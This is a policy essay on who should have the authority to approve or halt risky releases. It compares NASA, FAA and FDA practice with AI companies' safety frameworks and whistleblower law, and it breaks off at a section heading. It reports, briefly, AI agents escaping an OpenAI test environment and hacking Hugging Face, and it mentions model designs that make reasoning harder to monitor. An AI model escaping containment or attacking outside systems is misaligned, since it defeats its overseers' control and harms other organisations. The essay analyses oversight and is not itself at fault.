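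During the break Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, who had opposed the launch, now joined three other executives in recommending it, although nobody had produced new test results. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening, and the executives did not ask the engineers to vote. Mason had taken the decision away from the people whose job was to judge the seals and treated it as a business matter. This was a mistake by the criteria of Harris, Pritchard and Rabins, because the question required engineering expertise and seven lives depended on the answer.

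Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch, so an executive in Utah signed it instead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and everyone on board died. The commission found that the NASA officials who made the final decision to launch had not known about the engineers' objections.

Hardy's comment suggests that NASA needed Thiokol's concurrence in practice. But inside Thiokol, the engineers could only advise. McDonald's refusal had no effect because someone else was allowed to sign.

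The philosopher Michael Davis argued in *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991) that Lund should have decided as an engineer rather than as a manager, because his post required an engineer's judgement. Managers routinely balance risk against cost and deadlines, while engineers have agreed to put safety first. Davis treats a professional code as an agreement among engineers. Each engineer can resist pressure more easily if the others will resist it too, so an engineer who benefits from the agreement owes it to the others to keep it.

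The sociologist Diane Vaughan put much less weight on individual choices. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that NASA's managers had not knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. Engineers and managers had seen seal damage on earlier flights and judged it acceptable each time. Every safe return made the damage seem more normal, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. When Thiokol's engineers finally objected, they had less numerical evidence than NASA expected for any technical argument.

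Vaughan better explains why the shuttle was still flying with those seals in 1986. A veto for engineers might not have helped in the years when they themselves accepted the damage. But Davis is right about the night before the launch, when Thiokol's engineers had changed their minds and Lund could probably have stopped the launch by sticking to their advice.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from an OpenAI test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had warned top executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to a New York Times report republished by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the company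 could release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. But OpenAI's report on the hack supports part of the criticism. An internal team had noticed by 26 May that models under test had reached the internet, and the company admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*).

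As at Thiokol, people close to the work raised a problem and managers had a schedule to keep. But the OpenAI employees were asking for better monitoring, which would probably have cost less than cancelling a launch. OpenAI does sometimes listen to its researchers, whose concerns led it to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. In both cases, executives chose whether to act on the advice.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

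OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. Balesni and Korbak link their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. Both had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for evaluators at the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. After a news site published a story in September about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, the company looked for a leak. Its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, whom METR had brought in to help with the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI's investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing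 messages with him on Signal. Greenblatt denies leaking anything.

OpenAI said it fired the three for breaking "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three described in public, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns. The company also told NPR that each of them had violated policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

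The researchers all deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt, and that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to safety organisations. OpenAI told Korbak that the reason for his firing was how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI told Wang the reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it at once.

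It is unclear from the public evidence who is right. OpenAI has not disclosed what information it accuses the researchers of mishandling, and it may have legitimate reasons for keeping this private. A company has to be able to protect its designs, and using Signal for work without approval could be a breach. But a vague accusation is very hard to rebut, and all three researchers had been pressing OpenAI on safety, objecting in particular to new designs that would make a model's reasoning harder for people to monitor.

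The dismissals can discourage other employees whatever OpenAI's motive was. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with such organisations. Written rules would help employees comply and allow the company to show which rule a dismissed employee had broken. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models.

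In a letter on 29 October, twenty House Democrats also asked OpenAI what the three had shared and with whom, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*.

### Resignations and collective protest

An employee who resigns can speak more freely, though she loses her influence inside the company and sometimes a lot of money. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, left Anthropic in September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left before any of his shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Giving up those shares makes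 it less likely that he was exaggerating for money, though his warning could still be wrong.

Coxon objected to the industry's direction, not to a particular release. He told the news site Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he feared what it would do under more pressure. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's public agreement makes the warning harder to dismiss as one person's anxiety.

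A joint protest spreads the risk among many people. After the Hugging Face hack in July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for slower development so that safety research could catch up. In a post quoted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, Wang counted 1,386 signatories, including herself, and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier AI companies. The letter shows that many insiders shared the concern, but not that most did. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the idea of pacing in September, but only after Coxon's resignation had drawn wide attention, so it is hard to tell how much the letter contributed.

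### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws limit an employer's power to punish someone for a report. Most cover reports of illegal conduct, but releasing a dangerous AI model is often legal, so engineers who warn about a release may not be protected. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, goes further and treats two kinds of warning differently.

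According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee may report that a company has broken the law, which under SB 53 includes failing to follow its own published safety framework. For example, an engineer could report that her company had released a model without running the tests it had promised in its framework.

If the company followed its framework and an engineer still thinks the model is too dangerous, she has much less protection. To qualify, she must be a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. She must also have reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in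 damage, in a single incident. Only certain causes count, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes the risk that criminals will direct the model to attack hospitals, even though that is one of the main reasons to delay a release.

The law also restricts whom she may tell. The text published by FindLaw lists the state attorney general, federal authorities, her superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list outside evaluators, so conversations with METR or Greenblatt would probably not be protected under this section, though concerns that the three OpenAI researchers raised with their managers might be.

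An employee who sues has to show that her protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This demanding standard would make it risky for a company to rely on a vague reason for a dismissal. A court can also intervene before the trial, and it has to consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding whether to do so. The threat of damages matters more than the state's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation and trivial for a company with revenue of more than $500 million.

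New York's general whistleblower law is broader in some ways. It protects contractors, who often test models for AI companies, and covers dangers to even one person, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Connecticut has passed a narrower AI law with internal reporting channels and whistleblower protections, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, whether or not anyone has broken the law (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). The bill was still pending in November 2026, despite an attempt to fast-track it in September (The Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026).

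Even a perfect whistleblower law would protect engineers who report a danger without requiring anyone to act on the report. California's attorney general, for example, has no clear mandate to act on a reported danger if nobody has broken the law, so a release could go ahead even after an engineer made a fully protected report.

### Should one engineer be able to stop a release?

The case for an individual right to stop a release is that engineers often see a problem first and managers may not pass it on. The officials who launched Challenger never heard the engineers' objections. An engineer with a veto would not need to persuade several layers of management, each with a deadline. A mistaken delay also usually does less damage than a mistaken release, especially when the model's weights are released.

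However, the chance of a mistaken veto grows with the number of people who can veto a release. Suppose 100 engineers each have an independent 1% chance of wrongly judging a safe model to be unsafe. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Requiring two objectors lowers the chance to about 26%, and requiring three lowers it to about 8%. Colleagues who study the same test results will often make the same mistakes, so the real figures would differ. Requiring more objectors also lets the company overrule an engineer who alone has noticed a real fault.

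Engineers who agree on the evidence can still disagree about values. If each of them had a veto, the most cautious engineer would set the acceptable level of risk for everyone, including the people who would benefit from the model.

An engineer may also see only part of the evidence. Someone who tests a model's hacking skills may not know how well its safeguards work or what rivals have already released. Secrecy inside companies makes these gaps in knowledge worse, and executives can use them to dismiss any objection. The gaps are a good reason to show the objector the missing evidence before anyone makes a final decision.

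The right to object to a release does little good if engineers are afraid to use it. Many oil companies let any worker stop a job that looks unsafe. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had this authority in 2010, but nobody used it after an abnormal pressure test, and the well blew out that night. AI engineers could also feel pressure to stay quiet from colleagues who have worked on a model for months, and they could lose valuable shares if the company later fired them and gave a different reason.

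These objections are strong against a permanent veto for each engineer, but much weaker against a right to force a short delay. If two or three engineers could pause a release for a week, a mistake would delay it by only a week, and nobody would have to accept the most cautious person's limit permanently. Boisjoly and Thompson could have used such a right to postpone the Challenger launch until warmer weather. Waiting alone will not make an AI model safer, so the company would have to use the week to run the tests the objectors ask for and give the results to someone not responsible for the release date.

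## How do spaceflight, aviation and medicine divide such decisions?

NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decide whether something dangerous is safe enough to use. All three depend on evidence from its makers, but they give different people the power to object. NASA requires the agreement of engineers who do not work for the programme. The FAA lets a manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on the agency's behalf. The FDA makes its own decision, sometimes after outside experts have voted in public.

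| | NASA crewed flight | US aircraft certification | US drug approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the evidence? | NASA's engineers and its contractors | The manufacturer | The drug company |
| Who accepts the risk? | The programme manager | The FAA, which delegates many findings to the manufacturer's employees | The FDA |
| Who can stop the decision? | Technical authorities, the crew and the crew's supervisors, by withholding agreement | The FAA | The FDA |
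| What happens on disagreement? | It moves up both chains of command, if necessary to the head of NASA | FAA managers decide | Senior FDA officials decide; outside experts only advise |

### NASA after Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, and managers refused. Columbia broke apart during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

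According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the burden of proof had shifted to the engineers, who had to show that the shuttle was in danger. Without the pictures that could have shown this, they relied on a computer model, although the foam was 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. The burden of proof had also shifted to Thiokol's engineers the night before the Challenger launch.

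NASA had plenty of safety staff in 2003. It told the board investigating the loss of the shuttle Columbia that any employee could stop an operation at the mere glimmer of a problem, but the board found that this was not how things worked. The shuttle programme controlled the schedule, the budget, the technical requirements and the waivers that let a flight go ahead without meeting them. It also paid for the safety staff who were supposed to oversee it and decided how much of their time to buy. One official in Houston advised the programme on safety and also ran a safety review of the programme for headquarters, so he was assessing his own work. During Columbia's last flight, the safety staff in the key meetings were largely silent.

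NASA had tried to fix this before. After Challenger, the presidential commission told it to set up a safety office with direct authority and independence from the programmes. NASA set up the office in July 1986, but its head never got direct authority, and the safety staff still depended on the programmes for money. Government auditors pointed this out in 1990, but NASA still did not centralise the funding.

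The board contrasted NASA with organisations that keep technical authority away from the people responsible for cost and schedule. The US Navy's reactor programme does this, and it had logged more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The US Air Force has the non-profit Aerospace Corporation verify its rockets before launch. The board credited this checking with a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because commercial companies flew different rockets and the Navy also differed from NASA in its training, its record-keeping and its much longer experience with similar machines.

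In 2002, a task force had suggested that an independent safety office hold one of "three keys" needed for a launch, with NASA and its main contractor holding the others. The board considered this imperfect but wanted an independent body able to halt a launch. It recommended a technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and receive its funding directly from headquarters, according to the recommendation as published by Spaceflight Now. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

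### Who has to agree at NASA now

NASA responded by creating three technical authorities, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. It applied the arrangement to all its space flight programmes, according to its *Technical Authority FAQs*. When a risk to human safety remains after engineers have done what they can, the technical authorities must concur and the people who would bear the risk must consent before the programme manager formally accepts it.

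Astronauts and a member of their supervisory chain both have to consent to a risk. NASA explains in its safety policy that the supervisor's agreement protects people who might be reluctant to decline an inappropriate risk. An astronaut may have trained for years for one flight, and she could lose the next one if she turns it down. Employees who test a powerful AI model at the company that built it could find it equally hard to refuse.

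This rule comes fairly close to separating technical judgements from value judgements. Specialists examine the technical case, the crew decide what they are willing to risk, and a manager weighs the risk against the purpose of the mission. But the manager can't proceed just because she finds the purpose important enough.

If a technical authority refuses to concur, the dispute moves up both chains of command one level at a time. According to NASA's *General FAQs*, it can eventually reach the administrator, who runs the agency. A technical authority can therefore block a programme manager but not the administrator. Whoever overrules the specialists has to do so personally and, unlike the officials who launched Challenger, knows that they object.

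### The Starliner decisions

NASA had to decide in the summer of 2024 how to bring two astronauts home. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams had flown to the International Space Station on 5 June in Starliner, a new Boeing capsule, for a mission of eight to 14 days. Several of the capsule's thrusters failed as it approached the station. The astronauts could return in Starliner, as Boeing wanted, or wait months for a seat on a SpaceX capsule.

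Engineers spent weeks firing thrusters in orbit and on the ground without fully explaining the problem. Ken Bowersox, NASA's head of space operations, said the agency did not know how much it could use the thrusters on the way back before running into trouble, according to The Space Review. NASA decided in August to bring Starliner back empty. It landed safely in September, and the astronauts returned on the SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

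The safe landing doesn't show that NASA was too cautious, because a capsule with a 10% chance of killing its crew would still land safely nine times out of ten.

The need for concurrence seems to have affected NASA's decision about Starliner. Charles Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, said the programme favoured returning the crew on Starliner while other parts of NASA "were not in concurrence", according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. The programme could not outvote them, so uncertainty about the thrusters counted against using Starliner. NASA's head of safety, Russ DeLoach, had also been encouraging people to speak up, and accepted that this would slow the decision. But NASA had a good alternative in a SpaceX capsule, and without it the same uncertainty might have led to a different decision.

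NASA's later investigation was much harsher about how the agency had reached that point. In February 2026 NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, the most serious category, also used for Challenger and Columbia, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but NASA said it chose the category to reflect what could have happened. Scientific American reported that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, called the failures of decision-making and leadership more troubling than the faulty hardware.

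The decision to launch Starliner drew particularly strong criticism. Isaacman wrote in *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026) that NASA's case for flying was inadequate because it had never fully understood the thruster problems on earlier uncrewed flights. More than thirty scheduled launch attempts had added to the pressure to launch. Witnesses often believed that managers in NASA's commercial crew programme, which oversaw Starliner, could succeed only if the spacecraft launched. According to Aerospace America, the wish for a second company able to carry astronauts sometimes overrode technical concerns.

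NASA had required its technical authorities' agreement for years, and the launch still went ahead. Requiring agreement does little good if the people who must agree see incomplete evidence or want the same outcome as the programme. According to SpaceQ, investigators heard that NASA and Boeing shared data selectively and that teams outside the commercial crew programme felt shut out of critical decisions. Programme staff, meanwhile, felt overwhelmed by outside input. People saw the leaders of the programme and Boeing as too willing to take risks and dismissive of dissent.

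The investigators also found that nobody was sure who had the authority to decide, because the roles of Boeing and two NASA programmes overlapped. NASA's risk management rules require "clear, transparent, and definitive" processes for accepting risk, so the problem was how people applied them. The safety panel thought NASA should have declared a mishap soon after the capsule docked, which would have put its safety office in charge of the investigation. Instead, it stayed unclear who was responsible for the risk. Isaacman wrote that arguments about the return became unprofessional and that senior leaders were not involved enough.

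In May, Isaacman announced in *A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman* (2026) that NASA's associate administrator would also become its chief engineer, and that the directorates running missions would report directly to Isaacman instead of the associate administrator. He argued that this fits the Columbia board's conclusions, because the associate administrator will no longer run missions and can advise on them more objectively. That is a reasonable argument, but the arrangement relies heavily on one person, who also has to support the technical authorities "with a bias toward achieving the Agency's goals". Isaacman asked for proposals to strengthen the technical authorities while keeping each one independent.

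### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The FAA has to approve the design of an airliner before airlines can carry passengers in it. The manufacturer must show that the design meets a great many detailed requirements, and the FAA has too few engineers to check every calculation and test. For decades, it has authorized outsiders to decide whether a design meets some of these requirements. Its current system, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), lets a company manage this work itself, using employees who act on the FAA's behalf.

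When a committee of the US House of Representatives investigated the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 employees whose job included judging its aircraft as the FAA would. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them, but Boeing paid them and influenced their careers. Delegation has advantages. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best, and the FAA can concentrate on whatever is new or most dangerous. US passenger airlines had also gone nearly a decade without a major fatal crash while the FAA relied heavily on delegation.

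The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so one bad sensor could trigger it by mistake. That happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

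Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful in 2016, late in the design process. The original version could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, and the new one by up to 2.5 degrees. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements said they did not. By then the FAA had delegated much of the certification work on MCAS to Boeing and had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

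An international team of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), concluded that the FAA knew too little about the MCAS software to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. The FAA could decide which work to keep rather than delegate to Boeing, but it needed to understand the software to decide well, and delegation had left it dependent on Boeing for that information.

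In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. The House committee (2020), in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, found that some of the Boeing employees designated to act for the FAA knew about this test and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the designated employees who responded had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show that pressure caused the failure to report the MCAS test.

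FAA managers also sided with Boeing against several of the agency's own engineers, who thought the cables that control the MAX's rudder needed better protection from flying engine fragments. These engineers were in much the same position as Thiokol's, except that the managers who overruled them worked for the regulator. Moving a decision into government does not by itself give technical staff more influence over it.

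After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the Boeing 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It could have grounded the MAX at any time, but did so only on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after most other major regulators had acted.

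In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each new employee a company chooses for this work and assign its own safety advisers to them. A manager who interferes with a designated employee can face a civil penalty. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without the pilot. The FAA cannot delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees.

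These changes deal directly with what went wrong over MCAS, but they did not resolve the problem of divided loyalty. An expert review ordered by Congress reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its designated staff, which made interference harder, but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate. A month earlier, a panel had blown out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled its bolts. The fault was in manufacturing, not design, so the certification reforms might not have prevented it.

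The FAA has adjusted how much authority it delegates to Boeing as its confidence in the company has changed. It stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and did the same for the 787 in 2022. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years, and that September it let Boeing issue some of those certificates again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. This arrangement lets the FAA compare Boeing's work with its own, and the FAA can take the power back without stopping production.

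### Drug approval and the expert vote

A drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the FDA approves it. The company designs and pays for the trials, usually after discussing them with the agency. FDA reviewers get the detailed data and can run their own analysis, so they don't have to rely on the company's summary. They decide whether the drug works for a stated use and whether the benefits justify the risks.

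For difficult or important cases, the FDA can call an advisory committee of outside doctors, statisticians and other specialists, often with a patient representative. The members read documents from the company and the agency, hear from the public, and usually vote on questions the FDA has written. The agency does not have to follow the votes, and two studies have measured how often it does.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) compared advisory committees' recommendations from 2008 to 2015 with what the FDA then did. The agency departed from the committees' advice 22% of the time. In about three-quarters of those cases, it was stricter than the committee.

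*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval and colleagues, 2023) reviews the records of all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug advisory committees from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88%. It approved 97% of the new drugs that a committee had supported, but withheld approval from only 67% of those that a committee had opposed. The number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021.

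The FDA looks stricter than its advisers in one study and more lenient in the other, probably in part because the researchers counted different things. Daval and colleagues followed the drugs until November 2022, so a drug that the FDA rejected after a favourable vote and approved a few years later could count as agreement. A drug that failed to win a committee's support but was approved after another trial could count as disagreement, even though the FDA had better evidence than the committee did. The 33% of opposed drugs that reached the market therefore weren't all cases of the FDA overruling its advisers on the same evidence.

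A high rate of agreement doesn't show how much the committees influence the FDA. If the agency and a committee read the same trial results, they will often reach the same conclusion independently. To measure influence, researchers would need to know what the FDA would have done without the vote. The studies do show that the agency treats the votes as advice, because it departs from them fairly often.

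### Aducanumab

The FDA rejected such advice, for example, when it approved aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two trials with the same design in March 2019 after an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. When it analysed a fuller set of data, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% less than patients on a placebo, but the other trial still showed no benefit. Roughly four in ten patients on the high dose had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, which were visible on scans but often caused no symptoms.

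The FDA's clinical reviewers found the positive trial persuasive, but its statistical reviewer did not think the two trials together showed that the drug worked. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence of effectiveness, given everything else known about the drug. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain, and nobody voted yes.

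The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, on different grounds. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market if the drug affects something reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Aducanumab clearly removed amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The FDA required Biogen to run another trial to find out whether this helped patients.

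The committee had not voted on whether removing plaques was good enough evidence. The FDA wrote the questions, so it could get the committee's answer to one and base its decision on another. Three members resigned in protest, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the Daval study. An advisory vote is much less useful if the decision-maker can change the question afterwards without going back to the advisers.

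The FDA had a serious argument for approval. People with Alzheimer's had very few treatments, and many patients and families said they would accept a risky drug with an uncertain benefit. A panel of specialists has no special authority to make that choice for them. Two other drugs that remove amyloid later slowed patients' decline modestly in large trials, so the theory behind the approval had some basis. But the approval also exposed patients to brain swelling, and the drug cost up to $56,000 a year per patient, much of which taxpayers would have had to pay.

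Hospitals and insurers still had a say after the FDA approved aducanumab. Some large hospitals refused to give it to patients, and in 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to people in clinical trials. The advisory committee's public vote could not stop the approval, but it gave them good reason to be sceptical. In December 2022 a congressional investigation criticised unusually close contacts between the FDA and Biogen; the two had prepared a joint briefing document for the committee. Few patients ever took the drug, and Biogen announced in January 2024 that it was giving it up.

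### What carries over to AI

Several of these failures involved a kind of dependence that can arise in other industries too. The shuttle programme funded its own safety staff, Boeing controlled the careers of its designated employees, and the FDA set the questions for its advisers. AI companies have the same kind of influence over the people who test their models. Evaluators would be in a stronger position if someone other than the product team paid them, and if they could choose their own questions and see the underlying data.

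The MCAS case is also relevant to AI models that change after testing. Boeing made the software more powerful, and key officials kept working from an outdated understanding of it. An AI developer can give a tested model new tools or train it further before release. The simplest precaution is to require the developer to report such changes to everyone who relied on the earlier tests, and to let them withdraw their agreement.

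The technical standards would be much harder to copy. Aircraft engineers have a widely accepted target for failures that would destroy an airliner, about one in a billion flight hours, and long records of how components fail. Drug reviewers can compare treated patients with similar patients on a placebo. Even so, engineers misjudged how pilots would react to MCAS, and FDA reviewers disagreed about aducanumab. AI evaluators have much less to rely on. If an AI technical authority withheld its agreement because of an estimate as uncertain as METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol, the developer could fairly ask which accepted standard the model had failed to meet.

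The older systems also approve something for a defined use. NASA assessed one capsule for one trip home, and the FDA approves a drug for a particular disease. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, but a trained person still decides whether each patient should have it. A general-purpose AI model can write a school essay or look for weaknesses in a hospital's network, and usually no trained person decides whether each use is appropriate. Evaluators could assess a model more thoroughly for one use, such as work by vetted security researchers, than for everything the public might try.

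NASA could ask Wilmore and Williams whether they accepted the risk of flying, because it knew who would be on board. A patient can ask about side effects and refuse a drug. A person whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model, and nobody could have known beforehand to ask her. People on the ground during a rocket launch are in a similar position, and the FAA protects them separately by refusing to license a commercial launch if the expected number of casualties among the public is above one in 10,000. An AI regulator could set a comparable limit, but the evidence for estimating whether a model met it would be far weaker than it is for falling rocket debris.

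Review also takes time. The FAA took about five years to certify the 737 MAX, and the FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug within ten months of accepting the application. Amodei estimates that the leading US AI companies are only a few months apart. If only one of them had to wait ten months, its rivals could release several newer models in that time, and its customers would probably switch. A review that long could work only if it covered every leading developer, and even then a developer might replace its model internally while reviewers were still studying it.

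## Should the developer decide?

In spaceflight, aviation and medicine, people outside the team that built a product have a formal role in approving it, but AI companies still make most release decisions themselves. There are good arguments for leaving the decision with them, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic held back models they could have sold.

### What a developer can do that others cannot

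A developer has usually worked with a model for months before anyone else sees it. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. The developer's staff also know how they trained the model and what went wrong in the process. An outside assessor who arrives a few weeks before launch has to learn this from them.

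The developer is also the only party that can repair the model. A regulator that finds a weak safeguard can refuse permission, but the company's engineers have to fix it. A company can also move quickly, since it needs no hearing or court order to change its plans. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. (Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developers and users intend.)

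Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risk from AI depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how well the company can examine the model's inner workings, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, many of the decisions that matter come long before the release, and no outside body could approve each of them.

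Finally, a company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. Giving the decision to someone else could weaken this incentive, because the company could argue in court that it only did what a regulator had approved. Amodei wants to rule out that defence. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that AI companies should answer for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI legislation.

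These are strong arguments for relying on the developer's technical judgement, but much weaker ones for relying on its value judgements. Expertise does not entitle a company, any more than it entitles an engineer, to decide how much risk other people should accept.

### Who decides inside the companies

Safety frameworks usually name the people who decide. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, staff wrote one report on a model's dangerous capabilities and another on its safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversaw the policy, then made the final decision. They could ask for comments from inside and outside the company. Before deployment, they sent the decision and the safeguards report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

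Anthropic created the Trust so that trustees with no financial stake in the company could choose a majority of its directors. The policy required Anthropic to inform the Trust about deployments and consult it on policy changes, so the Trust's role in those decisions was advisory. It has more power indirectly, because the directors it chooses can replace the chief executive. But as Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

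The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a group of staff, the Safety Advisory Group, review test results and recommend what to do. The company's leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", and can act without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The committee's authority became more secure in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit foundation. To win the agreement of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI promised that the committee would belong to the foundation's board and could halt a release, even one that met the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the business's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.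 The committee therefore has a real veto, and a state official could act if OpenAI broke its promises. The committee's chair does not sit on the business's board, but at the time of the restructuring the foundation's other directors did, so most of the people supervising the business were also its directors.

Google DeepMind's framework is much vaguer. An earlier version named three internal councils that could review the company's safety decisions, but version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Microsoft gives designated senior executives authority over risk and places its framework under the company's ordinary governance, including internal audit.

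### How the frameworks scored

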